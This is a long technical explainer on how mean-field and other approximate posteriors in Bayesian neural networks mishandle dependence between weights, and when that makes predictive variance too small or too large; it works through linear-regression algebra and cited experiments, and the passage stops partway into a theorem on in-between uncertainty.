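# Parameter Dependence and Overconfidence in Bayesian Neural Networks

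## What an approximate posterior is and what overconfidence means

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to find one good setting, and the network uses that setting for every prediction. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages its predictions over that distribution. Averaging matters when many settings fit the training data about equally well. Their predictions are similar near the data but different elsewhere, which makes the averaged prediction less confident there.

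Much of the appeal of Bayesian neural networks is lower confidence in the right places. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) lists overconfidence among the inherent limitations of ordinary networks and presents Bayesian networks as an answer to it. But nobody can compute the exact posterior over the weights of a network of useful size, so practitioners use an approximation, very often one that treats every weight as independent of the others. This simplification may bring back the overconfidence that the Bayesian method was meant to fix.

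### From prior to prediction

Write w for the full set of weights and D for the training data, which consist of inputs xᵢ with their observed outputs yᵢ. The analysis begins with a prior p(w), a distribution over weights that the modeller fixes before seeing data. The usual choice is a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability of the observed outputs under one particular setting of the weights. For regression with a single output, Goan and Fookes (2020), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, use a Gaussian centred on the network's output f(x, w), with a known noise variance σ²:

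p(D | w) = ∏ᵢ N(yᵢ; f(xᵢ, w), σ²)

Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data have come in:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator p(D) is the integral of the numerator over every possible setting of the weights. With millions of weights that integral is out of reach, which is why approximation enters at all. Predictions for a new input x′ come from the posterior predictive, the average of the network's predictions over the posterior:

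p(y′ | x′, D) = ∫ p(y′ | x′, w) p(w | D) dw

Given S settings w₁, …, w_S drawn from the posterior or from a substitute for it, the integral is approximated by the average (1/S) Σₛ p(y′ | x′, wₛ). Suppose two plausible settings assign an image to the class "cat" with probabilities 0.99 and 0.41. A network using only the first setting would give a probability of 0.99, while the average is 0.70.

Two kinds of uncertainty end up in that prediction. In the regression model above they add:

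Var(y′) = σ² + Var[f(x′, w)]

The first term is noise in the data, often called aleatoric uncertainty, and more data of the same kind will not shrink it. The second is uncertainty about the weights, or epistemic uncertainty, which falls as data accumulate. In the standard illustration, given in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a model learns a sine curve from points between −π and π, and its predicted spread widens outside that range, where it has no training data. The split is less clean than the formula suggests, because the same variability may count as noise under one model and as ignorance under another (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*). Dependence between weights can affect the variance only through the second term, Var[f(x′, w)].

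### How the approximations represent the posterior

Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member q closest to the posterior. Closeness here means a small reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(w) log [ q(w) / p(w | D) ] dw

The objective averages over q, so it heavily penalises q for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, and penalises it much less for leaving out regions where the posterior has plenty. Mean-field variational inference (MFVI) restricts q to products of one Gaussian per weight, q(w) = ∏ᵢ N(wᵢ; μᵢ, sᵢ²). It stores a mean and a variance for each weight and cannot represent any dependence between weights.

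A structured posterior keeps some of the dependence between weights. Goan and Fookes trace the idea to Barber and Bishop, who gave the approximating Gaussian a full covariance matrix. That matrix grows with the square of the number of weights (one layer with a million weights has about 500 billion distinct covariances), so Barber and Bishop also proposed a form with fewer parameters, made of a diagonal plus a few correlated directions. A variant in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) writes each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices and puts the distributions on those, so weights that share a factor vary together.

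The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian at a peak of the posterior, with its covariance taken from the curvature of the log posterior there. With the full curvature matrix, it captures the correlation between every pair of weights around that one peak. The popular Kronecker-factored version keeps correlations within a layer but drops those between layers, and the diagonal version drops them all. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to the weights that stochastic gradient descent passes through late in training. Its covariance is a diagonal plus a low-rank part, so it can represent correlations only along the few directions in which the recent training steps moved.

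Monte Carlo dropout applies dropout, a training technique, at prediction time. It switches off randomly chosen units, repeats the prediction many times and averages the results. The weights leaving a switched-off unit all go to zero together, so they are dependent, but this dependence is fixed and the data do not shape it. Different units drop out independently. Deep ensembles are several networks trained from different random starts. Each network's weights fit one another, so an ensemble reflects how weights co-vary between distant solutions but not how they vary around any single solution. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, call ensembles a strong baseline for predictive uncertainty but a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases.

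Sampling methods do not assume a shape for the posterior. Stochastic-gradient samplers, such as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, add noise to training steps so that the weights keep moving through the posterior instead of settling. Their samples can in principle capture any dependence among the weights, but finite step sizes and small-batch gradients bias them in practice. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, and follows its motion over a landscape whose valleys are the probable settings. It then accepts or rejects the end point to correct numerical error. As the number of samples grows, they approach the exact posterior, including its dependence, so HMC is the usual reference. Gillis and Trappenberg note that approximations that take less computation often differ substantially from full-batch HMC.

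HMC still takes a lot of computation, but sampling methods in general are no longer limited to toy problems. According to Sommer and Rügamer, sampling from a good starting point now takes about as long as the training that found that point, and one of their examples is a fine-tuned language model with 218 million sampled weights. Assuming independence is therefore more of a choice than it was ten years ago.

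### Marginals, dependence and a picture with two weights

To ask whether an approximation has the wrong dependence, one has to separate dependence from everything else. The marginal of a weight is its distribution on its own, ignoring the others. Sklar's theorem, which Aich, Aich and Wade (2025), in *Measuring Sample Quality with Copula Discrepancies*, take as their starting point, says that any joint distribution with continuous marginals splits in exactly one way into those marginals and a remainder:

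H(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d))

Here H is the probability that every weight i is at or below its value xᵢ, and Fᵢ(xᵢ) is the probability that weight i alone is. The copula C takes these separate probabilities and returns the joint one. If there are two weights and x₁ and x₂ are their medians, both inputs to C are 0.5. C then returns 0.25 if the weights are independent, 0.5 if they always rise and fall together, and 0 if one always falls when the other rises. The marginals are the same in all three cases. For a Gaussian, the correlation matrix determines the copula. A mean-field approximation sets C to the product of its inputs before any data arrive.

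The effect on predictions is easiest to see in a model with two weights, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose the two inputs were nearly equal throughout the training data. The data then constrain the sum w₁ + w₂ much more tightly than the difference, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount fits almost as well. The posterior is a long, thin ridge. Let each weight have variance 1 and their correlation be −0.9. The table gives the variance of f for an input like the training data, (1, 1), and for one unlike it, (1, −1).

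| Distribution over the two weights | Variance of each weight | Variance of f at (1, 1) | Variance of f at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1 | 0.20 | 3.80 |
| Same marginals, made independent | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| MFVI | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Removing the correlation while keeping the marginals makes the predictive variance ten times too large at (1, 1) and about half the correct value at (1, −1). MFVI changes the marginals too. An independent Gaussian with the correct marginals would extend far beyond the sides of the ridge, which the reverse KL divergence penalizes, so the optimum shrinks each variance to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The resulting predictive variance is a tenth of the exact value at (1, −1) and nearly double it at (1, 1).

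The second discrepancy contradicts the field's usual summary. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan, in *Linear Response Methods for Accurate Covariance Estimates from Mean Field Variational Bayes*, write that mean-field methods have a well-known tendency to underestimate the uncertainty of model variables, sometimes severely. That is true of the individual weights in the table. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) illustrates a similar case with two weights, where the exact posterior takes up more volume but the MFVI posterior is wider along the line where the data lie.

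### Two senses of overconfidence

The (1, −1) entry for MFVI shows overconfidence relative to the exact posterior, meaning that the approximation predicts with less uncertainty than exact Bayesian inference would in the same model. Detecting this requires the exact answer, from algebra in simple models or a long HMC run in small networks, but no test labels. The result applies only to that input, since the same approximation can be overconfident at one input and underconfident at another.

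People who deploy a classifier usually mean something else by the word. A model is overconfident relative to the data when it is wrong more often than its stated probabilities imply. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) makes this exact for each level of confidence p, where confidence is the probability that the model gives to its preferred class:

Δ(p) = p − P(preferred class is correct | confidence = p)

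If the model is right on 80% of the inputs where its confidence is 90%, then Δ(0.9) = 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. A positive value means the model is overconfident.

An approximation can have one of these properties without the other. When the prior and likelihood correctly describe how the data arose, the exact posterior predictive is calibrated on average, and narrower intervals around the same centre will miss more often than they should. Real networks have no such guarantee, because an exact posterior built on a poor prior or a wrong noise model can itself be overconfident or underconfident. If it is too wide, a narrower approximation may do better. Similarly, deep-learning researchers have found in practice that a cold posterior, one artificially sharpened by raising it to a power 1/T with T below 1, often predicts better than the unsharpened version.

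The most common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N test predictions into M bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin Bₘ by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

The absolute value in the ECE discards the direction of the error. If half of a model's predictions have confidence 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.6 and are right 70% of the time, the ECE is 0.1, the same as if the model were overconfident by 0.1 throughout. A high ECE is therefore not enough to show overconfidence. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) proposes a signed version without the absolute value, which is negative for a predominantly overconfident model. In the example it would be zero, because the errors cancel. The paper found that such cancellation is rare in practice, since most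 of the models it tested were either overconfident on nearly all predictions or underconfident on nearly all of them. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids the problem by splitting the calibration error into overconfident and underconfident parts that add up to the total.

ECE is also blind to how informative the predictions are. On a balanced two-class problem, a model that answers 50% every time scores a perfect zero. The negative log-likelihood on test data does not have that gap:

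NLL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, D)

with the approximate posterior predictive in place of the exact one. Confident mistakes dominate it. An error made with 90% confidence in a two-class problem contributes 2.3, one made with 99% confidence contributes 4.6, and a correct answer at 99% only 0.01. For a Gaussian prediction with mean m and variance s², each test point contributes

½ log(2πs²) + (y − m)² / (2s²)

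If the squared error averages 1, this score is smallest at s² = 1. Understating the variance fourfold adds about 0.81 to the average, and overstating it fourfold adds about 0.32. The score therefore penalizes understating the variance more than overstating it by the same factor. However, a poor score alone does not show whether the variance is too small or too large, and a good score does not guarantee that the posterior approximation is accurate.

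### The claim and its three links

The suspicion that treating weights as independent does damage is nearly as old as Bayesian neural networks. In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay (1992) rejected the diagonal approximation, which drops every covariance between weights, because the parameters are strongly correlated in the posterior. He was judging how well the approximation fits and made no claim about calibration. Farquhar, Smith and Gal observe in *Is Mean-field Good Enough for Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks?* that many later researchers took his remark for granted and worked on structured covariances. They question whether its premise holds in deep networks.

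Aich and colleagues go further, writing that in Bayesian neural networks a failure to capture the dependence between parameters "can lead to overconfident and unsafe predictions". They use this claim to motivate a diagnostic that compares copulas, but they do not test it on neural networks; their tests use pairs of variables and synthetic data. Their concern also differs slightly from MacKay's. A diagonal Gaussian cannot represent the dependence between weights that are correlated in the true posterior, whereas the fast samplers that concern Aich and colleagues could represent it but may not reach it.

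Put together, the claim is that errors in the dependence between weights make Bayesian neural networks overconfident. It holds only if each of three links does:

1. The approximate posterior has the wrong dependence. For mean-field methods this comes down to how strongly the weights of a realistic network are correlated under the exact posterior, and whether those correlations matter in function space, that is, for the functions the weights compute. Many different settings of the weights can compute the same function.

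2. The wrong dependence makes the predictive variance too small. The ridge with two weights shows that the sign can go either way, so the answer turns on which inputs one asks about. It also turns on what the approximation does to the marginals while it ignores the correlations.

3. The smaller variance leaves predictions miscalibrated on real data. Here overconfidence relative to the exact posterior has to become overconfidence relative to the data, and noise can absorb the difference. If σ² is 1 and an approximation cuts the variance due to the weights from 0.2 to 0.02, the predictive standard deviation falls only from 1.10 to 1.01, which few test sets would reveal. With σ² at 0.01 the same cut takes it from 0.46 to 0.17.

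## How ignoring dependence changes predictive variance in linear regression

In linear regression, the exact posterior, the mean-field approximation and the predictions from both have closed forms, so we can work out algebraically whether ignoring dependence makes predictive variance too small. The setting is also relevant to neural networks, because a network's last layer is a linear regression on the features that the earlier layers compute.

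The model is y = w·x plus noise. It has P weights, the noise variance σ² is known, and the prior makes every weight an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/α. Stack the N training inputs as the rows of a matrix X. The posterior is then Gaussian with covariance

S = (XᵀX/σ² + αI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The observed outputs do not appear in S. They move the centre of the posterior, but its width and correlations depend only on where the training inputs lie.

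### Marginal terms and cross terms

At an input x, the variance of the prediction f = w·x is

Var(f) = xᵀSx = Σₚ xₚ² Sₚₚ + Σₚ≠ᵣ xₚ xᵣ Sₚᵣ

The sum over single weights needs only the marginal variances Sₚₚ, so dependence between weights affects only the sum over pairs. For the two-weight ridge described earlier, the formula becomes x₁² + x₂² − 1.8x₁x₂. The marginals alone give a variance of 2 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1), while including the cross term gives the exact values of 0.2 and 3.8.

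Dropping the correlation therefore raises the variance when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. Each case covers half of the possible directions of x.

Any distribution with independent weights, whatever their variances, has the same predictive variance at (1, 1) as at (1, −1). This is because the signs of the inputs affect only the cross term, which is zero under independence. The exact variances at these two inputs differ by a factor of 19, so a mean-field approximation must be badly wrong at one or both of them, and its marginal variances determine which.

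### Why MFVI shrinks each variance

MFVI does more than delete the cross terms. Write Q for its covariance, a diagonal matrix with entries s₁², …, s_P², and m and μ for the approximate and exact means. The reverse KL divergence between the two Gaussians is, up to a constant,

½ [ Tr(S⁻¹Q) − log det Q + (m − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(m − μ) ]

where Tr, the trace, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. The last term vanishes at m = μ, so MFVI finds the right mean, and its predictions can differ from the exact ones only in their variance. Because Q is diagonal, the rest reduces to one separate problem per weight:

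½ Σₚ [ (S⁻¹)ₚₚ sₚ² − log sₚ² ]

Setting the derivative with respect to sₚ² to zero gives

sₚ² = 1 / (S⁻¹)ₚₚ

For the ridge, both diagonal entries of S⁻¹ are 1/0.19, which is where MFVI's variance of 0.19 per weight comes from.

The quantity 1/(S⁻¹)ₚₚ has a plain meaning. For a Gaussian it is the variance that weight p would still have if all the other weights were known. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, use this to explain the shrinkage through the law of total variance:

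Var(wₚ) = E[ Var(wₚ | other weights) ] + Var( E[wₚ | other weights] )

MFVI keeps the first term on the right and drops the second, which measures how much the conditional mean of wₚ varies with the other weights. On the ridge, w₁ has a marginal variance of 1, but its variance given w₂ is only 0.19.

In the regression model the diagonal of S⁻¹ is easy to read off, and the result is

sₚ² = 1 / (α + Σₙ xₙₚ²/σ²)

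where xₙₚ is feature p of training input n. Products of different features are absent. MFVI's variances depend on how large each feature was in training and not at all on how the features varied together, so two datasets with the same feature sizes get the same Q, even if the features are uncorrelated in one and near copies of each other in the other.

Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove that the shrinkage is general. Whenever a factorised Gaussian minimises the reverse KL divergence to a correlated one, no marginal variance comes out too large and at least one comes out too small. They also solve the case in which every pair of n variables has the same positive correlation ε. MFVI then multiplies each true variance by

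(1 − ε)(1 + (n − 1)ε) / (1 + (n − 2)ε)

With ε = 0.5 this factor is 0.75 for two variables and 0.55 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as n grows.

The trade-off in their title concerns entropy, which for a Gaussian measures the volume the distribution fills. Shrinking the variances lowers the entropy of the approximation, while removing the correlations ("delinkage") raises it, because independent variables fill more volume than correlated ones with the same marginals. On the two-weight ridge, shrinkage lowers the entropy by 1.66 natural-log units and delinkage raises it by 0.83. The net effect is always a loss of entropy, but the loss can be small. In the equal-correlation case, the entropy error per variable goes to zero as n grows, even though every variance stays too small by the factor 1 − ε.

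With 100 weights and ε = 0.5, the exact posterior has variance 50.5 in the direction where all the weights rise together and 0.5 in the 99 perpendicular directions. MFVI gives 0.505 in every direction, which is almost exactly right for the 99 but a hundred times too small for the other. This error has little effect on a measure of overall fit such as entropy, but a prediction at the input (1, 1, …, 1) depends only on the direction that MFVI gets wrong. A regression posterior takes this shape when the data tightly constrain every combination of weights except one. MFVI then greatly underestimates the uncertainty of predictions at inputs that rely on that combination.

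Margossian and Saul also tried six targets that are not Gaussian, including a regression with yes-or-no outcomes, a disease-mapping model and a model of genetic data. For five of them, they took reference variances from 16,000 draws of a long sampling run. For the sixth, a mixture of two well-separated Gaussians, they calculated the variances directly. MFVI underestimated the variances on average in all six. In a small hierarchical model, however, it overestimated some individual variances, so the guarantee that MFVI never overestimates the variance of any weight is specific to Gaussian posteriors. All these comparisons are between distributions over parameters, not predictions.

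### Averages over all input directions

If test inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the average of xᵀAx is proportional to the trace of A, and it equals the trace if the features are independent standard normals. The cross terms average to zero because their positive and negative values cancel. For the ridge, the average is 2 under the exact posterior, still 2 if the correlation is removed and the marginals are kept, and 0.38 under MFVI.

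On average, then, MFVI's overconfidence comes entirely from its shrunken marginals, not from dropping the correlations itself. Dependence is still the underlying cause, because the marginals shrink only when the exact posterior has correlations. In that case, minimizing the reverse KL divergence over independent distributions gives one whose variances are too small.

Minimising the forward KL divergence instead would keep every marginal variance correct, but the predictive variances would still be wrong. It is also seldom practical, because it requires averaging over the exact posterior, which is usually intractable. Margossian and colleagues prove that a factorised approximation to a correlated distribution can match at most one of three measures of uncertainty: the marginal variances, the marginal precisions (the diagonal of S⁻¹), or the determinant of the covariance, which measures volume.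 MFVI matches the precisions. On the ridge, matching the volume instead would give each weight a variance of 0.44. The predictive variance would then be 0.87 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1), which is still too large at the first input and too small at the second.

An average can also hide a bad worst case. Goplerud, Papaspiliopoulos and Zanella (2023), in *Partially factorized variational inference for high-dimensional mixed models*, measure the worst case directly. They take the ratio of approximate to exact variance for every linear combination of the parameters and record the smallest:

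min over v of (vᵀQv) / (vᵀSv) = 1 / λ_max(SQ⁻¹)

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. In linear regression a linear combination of the weights is a prediction, so this is the ratio at the input where the approximation is most overconfident. For the ridge it is 0.1, at (1, −1). They prove that the ratio never exceeds 1 for this kind of approximation to a Gaussian.

Goplerud and colleagues study the mixed model, a regression with a separate coefficient for each member of a group, such as each state in an opinion survey. The standard approximation treats the sets of coefficients (for states, age bands and so on) as independent of one another. Under certain assumptions about the design, they prove that the worst-case ratio shrinks as observations and parameters are added, so the approximation gets worse with more data. Restoring the dependence between selected sets of coefficients removes this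 deterioration, and the computation still grows only linearly. This is strong evidence that missing dependence can cause severe overconfidence in a widely used model. However, the result concerns the worst combination of coefficients, and inputs in practice may not lie near it.

### Inputs that resemble the training data

Test inputs usually resemble the training inputs rather than coming equally from every direction, and for such inputs MFVI overestimates predictive variance. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers et al.) gives the full argument, comparing MFVI with the exact posterior in the regression model above, with prior and noise variance both correct.

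They begin from the principal axes of the posterior, the perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_P along which it has variances δ₁, …, δ_P. (In matrix terms these are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of S.) Let cₚₖ be the squared cosine of the angle between the axis of weight p and the direction vₖ. For each weight these numbers add up to 1, and

Sₚₚ = Σₖ cₚₖ δₖ, while 1/sₚ² = Σₖ cₚₖ/δₖ

The exact marginal variance is a weighted arithmetic mean of the δₖ. MFVI's variance is the harmonic mean of the same numbers with the same weights, so it is pulled toward the smallest values. For the ridge, δ is 0.1 along (1, 1) and 1.9 along (1, −1), each with weight ½, so the exact variance is 1 and MFVI's is 0.19.

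Each MFVI variance is a harmonic mean of the δ values, so it is at least as large as the smallest δ. Along the direction with that smallest variance, MFVI must therefore be too wide or, at best, exactly right. If the prior treats all directions alike, this direction is the first principal component of the training data, the direction in which the inputs vary most. The data determine the weights most precisely along this direction, and MFVI underestimates that precision.

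Let R(v) be MFVI's predictive variance at v divided by the exact one. MFVI's overestimates and underestimates balance in the sense that R averages exactly 1 over the principal axes of the posterior. On the ridge, R is 0.19/0.1 = 1.9 along (1, 1) and 0.19/1.9 = 0.1 along (1, −1), which average to 1. Odgers and colleagues say they have no intuitive explanation for the rule, but it has a short proof. The ratios add up to Tr(S⁻¹Q) = Σₚ (S⁻¹)ₚₚ sₚ², and each term of that sum is 1 because MFVI sets sₚ² = 1/(S⁻¹)ₚₚ.

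MFVI can still be wrong on average despite this balance, which weights every axis equally, however rarely inputs lie along it. The balance also concerns ratios of variances, whereas averaging over isotropic inputs adds up the variances themselves. On the ridge, MFVI is too wide only for inputs within about 13 degrees of the line x₁ = x₂, which make up 14% of all directions, and too narrow for the other 86%.

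The main theorem of the paper concerns that 14%. Let Γ = XᵀX/N, so that the average of xᵀAx over the training inputs is Tr(ΓA). Rearranging the formula for S gives Γ = (σ²/N)(S⁻¹ − αI). Substituting, and using Tr(S⁻¹S) = P and Tr(S⁻¹Q) = P, produces

- exact average variance: (σ²/N)(P − α Tr S)
- MFVI average variance: (σ²/N)(P − α Tr Q)
- excess of MFVI over exact: (σ²α/N)(Tr S − Tr Q)

MFVI shrinks the marginal variances, so Tr Q is smaller than Tr S and the excess is positive whenever the weights are correlated. The same shrinkage makes the predictive variance too small on average over inputs from all directions and too large on average over inputs like the training data, and the size of one error determines the size of the other. Restoring the correct marginal variances would increase the excess, because each entry of the diagonal covariance would grow or stay the same.

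The ridge fits this exactly if the prior variance is 1.9 and every training input lies on the line x₁ = x₂. The posterior variance along (1, −1) then equals the prior variance, and MFVI's predictive variance is 1.9 times the exact one at every training input.

The excess matters more when there are more weights per data point. Since α Tr S is at most P, the excess is at most σ²P/N. With a hundred data points per weight, it adds less than 1% to the noise variance, which is negligible. With more weights than data points, as is usual in deep learning, the bound is larger than the noise variance, so the excess could be too.

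### When there are many more weights than directions in the data

Odgers and colleagues prove that, in an extreme case, MFVI's predictive variance at any input approaches the prior's as the number of features P grows. In this case, all the training inputs lie on the line where all P features are equal, so the data inform only one combination of the weights and leave the other P − 1 at the prior.

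That limit holds only if the inputs keep the same norm as P grows, a condition the paper's set-up does not state. If each feature keeps its size instead, the norm grows with every added weight, and MFVI's variance per weight does not depend on P. MFVI's predictions along the line still widen relative to the exact ones as P grows, but they do not revert to the prior.

With lengths held fixed, the formula for sₚ² gives 1/(α + L/(Pσ²)), where L is the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs. Take α = 1 and L = 9σ². The exact variance for an input of length 1 is then 0.1 along the line and 1 at right angles to it, whatever P is. MFVI has the same variance in both directions:

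| Number of weights | MFVI variance | Ratio to exact, along the data | Ratio to exact, at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 6.4 | 0.64 |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.99 |

The ratios average 1 in every row because the number of directions at right angles to the data grows with P. With 1,024 weights, 1,023 directions are each too narrow by less than 1%, and the one direction the data occupy offsets them by being ten times too wide. This is the reverse of the equal-correlation example, where the one direction with a large error was the one the data had missed.

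*Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2025) independently reaches a similar conclusion for an even simpler approximation, a Gaussian with one variance shared by all the weights. Its regression uses random Fourier features, which are cosine functions of the input with randomly drawn frequencies, scaled so that the feature vector keeps about the same length however many features there are. The best shared variance then follows the same formula as the table, and Harvey and colleagues prove that it tends to the prior variance as the number of features grows and the data stay fixed. For a signal of scale 1 and 20 data points with noise variance 0.01, the best shared variance is 0.34 of the prior variance at 1,024 features and 0.98 at 100,000.

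In their experiment, on 20 noisy points from a sine curve with 1,024 features, the standard variational objective underfitted and gave too much predictive variance. Their remedy multiplies the likelihood term by the number of weights divided by the number of data points, here about 51, as though each point appeared 51 times in the data. Near the data, this came closer to the exact mean and variance than the other approximations they compared, even though two of those had a separate variance for each weight. Far from the data, its variance was too small, as one would expect, because rescaling a covariance of the wrong shape can fit one region only at the expense of another.

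### Temperature as a correction

A cold posterior involves the same kind of trade-off. In this regression model, raising the posterior to the power 1/T before fitting MFVI leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies every variance by T. The temperature at which MFVI matches the exact variance at a given input is therefore the exact variance divided by the MFVI variance at T = 1. For the ridge, this temperature is 0.53 at (1, 1) and 10 at (1, −1). In the table's example with 1,024 weights, it is 0.10 along the data and 1.01 at right angles to them.

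Odgers and colleagues confirmed this pattern by simulation, averaging the negative log-likelihood on test data over 10,000 repetitions of the single-line problem with 2 and with 1,024 weights. For test inputs on the line, the best temperature T was below 1 in both cases and much lower with 1,024 weights. In the larger case, MFVI at T = 1 did far worse than using the single most probable setting of the weights, which has no weight uncertainty. Setting T too low increased the negative log-likelihood less than setting it too high, because the exact variance was much closer to zero than to the prior variance.

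For test inputs at right angles to the data, the 2-weight result reversed, and warm posteriors (T > 1) scored better. With 1,024 weights, the best temperature was about 1 because both MFVI's variance and the exact variance were close to the prior's.

This is one of several possible explanations for why cold posteriors often predict better, and the only one here that doesn't require a flaw in the prior, the likelihood or the data. On this account, the cold posterior corrects the error from ignoring dependence when inputs are familiar, but makes it worse when they are unfamiliar.

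### From straight lines to curves and networks

Replacing the raw features of a linear model with fixed nonlinear functions of the input, called basis functions, makes the model flexible without changing the algebra. Odgers and colleagues fitted a smooth wavy curve with 16 bell-shaped basis functions and again with 1,024. The exact predictions hardly differed. MFVI matched them well with 16 functions, but with 1,024 its intervals around the data were far too wide. Lowering the temperature corrected them.

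They then tested real regression datasets from the public UCI repository, using the selection from *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019). For each dataset, they sorted the examples by one feature and held out part of the range as an out-of-distribution test set, then randomly split the rest into training data and an in-distribution test set. The model had 500 bell-shaped basis functions, and they set its noise level, prior variance and length scale by maximising the exact marginal likelihood. For 15 such splits, they searched a grid of 100 temperatures for the one that brought MFVI's predictions closest to the exact posterior's, by several measures of closeness.

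On the training inputs and the in-distribution test inputs, the best temperature was below 1 for every dataset and every definition. Out of distribution it was always higher than in distribution, and often above 1. The features overlap heavily and come from real data, so the pattern does not require inputs that lie on a perfect line. The experiment compared MFVI with the exact posterior, not with held-out outcomes, so it shows only that MFVI is underconfident relative to the exact posterior in distribution and often overconfident relative to it out of distribution.

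The same paper offers slight evidence on neural networks, which Odgers and colleagues call preliminary. They used IVON, an optimiser that performs MFVI during ordinary training, to train two networks on points from a one-dimensional sine curve. Both networks had two layers, with 16 units per layer in one and 512 in the other. Both fitted the curve reasonably well, but the larger one had much wider intervals over the region where the data lay. This is the direction the linear theory predicts, and it agrees with the known tendency of some mean-field networks to revert to the prior as their width grows. But there was no exact posterior for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the increase in interval width is error. Changing a network's width also changes its prior over functions.

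Unlike a regression, a network also learns its own features. In *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict properties of molecules, with ordinary weights everywhere except in a mean-field output layer. Given the features z that reach that layer, the predictive variance is close to Σᵢ zᵢ²sᵢ², the variance formula without its cross terms. As they increased the training data from 1% to 20% of the available data, the average standard deviation of the output weights rose from 0.05 to 0.11, but the predictive uncertainty fell. The network had moved its features toward the weights with small variances, and when the researchers added penalties that disrupted this alignment, the uncertainty rose again.

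In regression with fixed features, more data can only reduce each of MFVI's weight variances, but in Choi and colleagues' experiments these variances grew while the predictions became more certain. The variances of individual weights in a trained network are therefore a poor guide even to whether its predictive uncertainty is rising or falling. Choi and colleagues did not compare their predictions with an exact posterior, so their experiments do not show whether the learned alignment makes the missing cross terms matter more or less.

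## Neural networks that are too sure between clusters of data

The strongest evidence that treating weights as independent makes neural networks overconfident comes from small regression problems, where researchers can check a network against the exact posterior, which Choi and colleagues did not have. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) studied datasets whose inputs fall into two well-separated clusters. The data determine the function closely inside each cluster, but many different curves would fit in the gap, so a good model should be less sure there. Approximations with independent weights mostly lack this extra uncertainty, which Foong, Burt and colleagues call "in-between uncertainty".

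### Why the exact posterior is unsure in the gap

Suppose a network with one input and one hidden unit computes f(x) = w·max(0, x + v), where max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The output stays at zero until x = −v, where it has a kink, and then rises with slope w. If the data fix the function at two points, f(−1) = 0 and f(1) = 2, the kink can sit anywhere between them as long as w(1 + v) = 2. With v = 1 the slope is 1, and with v = 0 it is 2. Both functions pass through the data, but at x = 0 the first equals 1 and the second equals 0.

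The exact posterior spreads along the curve w(1 + v) = 2, so its predictions are certain at the data and uncertain between them. This requires strong dependence, because v determines w. If we instead draw v from {0, 1} and w from {1, 2} independently, f(1) can be 1, 2 or 4. The variance of f is then 1.19 at the data point x = 1 and 0.69 in the gap at x = 0. An independent approximation can fit the data only by shrinking the variances of v and w, which also removes the uncertainty in the gap.

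*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, the workshop paper that first described the problem, makes this argument with two hidden units. It adds that, in practice, MFVI switches off some hidden units entirely to minimize the number of variances it has to shrink.

A toy example does not establish how the exact posterior of a realistic network behaves. In Bayesian linear regression on the raw inputs, for instance, even the exact variance xᵀSx is bowl-shaped, with no bump between clusters. Foong and colleagues therefore compared the approximations with two references, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units and a dataset with clusters around (−1, −1) and (1, 1).

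The first reference was HMC with 250,000 samples. The second was a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. As a Bayesian network's hidden layers widen, its prior and posterior over functions converge to those of a particular Gaussian process. For regression, that limiting posterior has a closed form.

The two references were almost indistinguishable, and both were much less certain near the origin than at the clusters. MFVI and Monte Carlo dropout were as confident between the clusters as at them. All four started from the same modelling assumptions, so the missing uncertainty must be due to the approximations.

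The prior matters for this comparison. Many practitioners put a standard Gaussian prior on every weight. In a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, this gives the output a prior standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin. Foong and colleagues divided each weight's prior variance by the number of inputs to its layer, which keeps the outputs at a reasonable scale. They did not consider whether a poor prior and a poor approximation might together give useful uncertainty estimates.

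### What independent weights cannot represent

Two theorems explain the result for networks with one hidden ReLU layer. In both, Var[f(x)] is the variance of the network's output under the approximate posterior, without observation noise.

**Theorem 1 (factorised Gaussian).** Give every weight and bias its own independent Gaussian. Let r be a point on the line segment from p to q, and suppose that one of these conditions holds:

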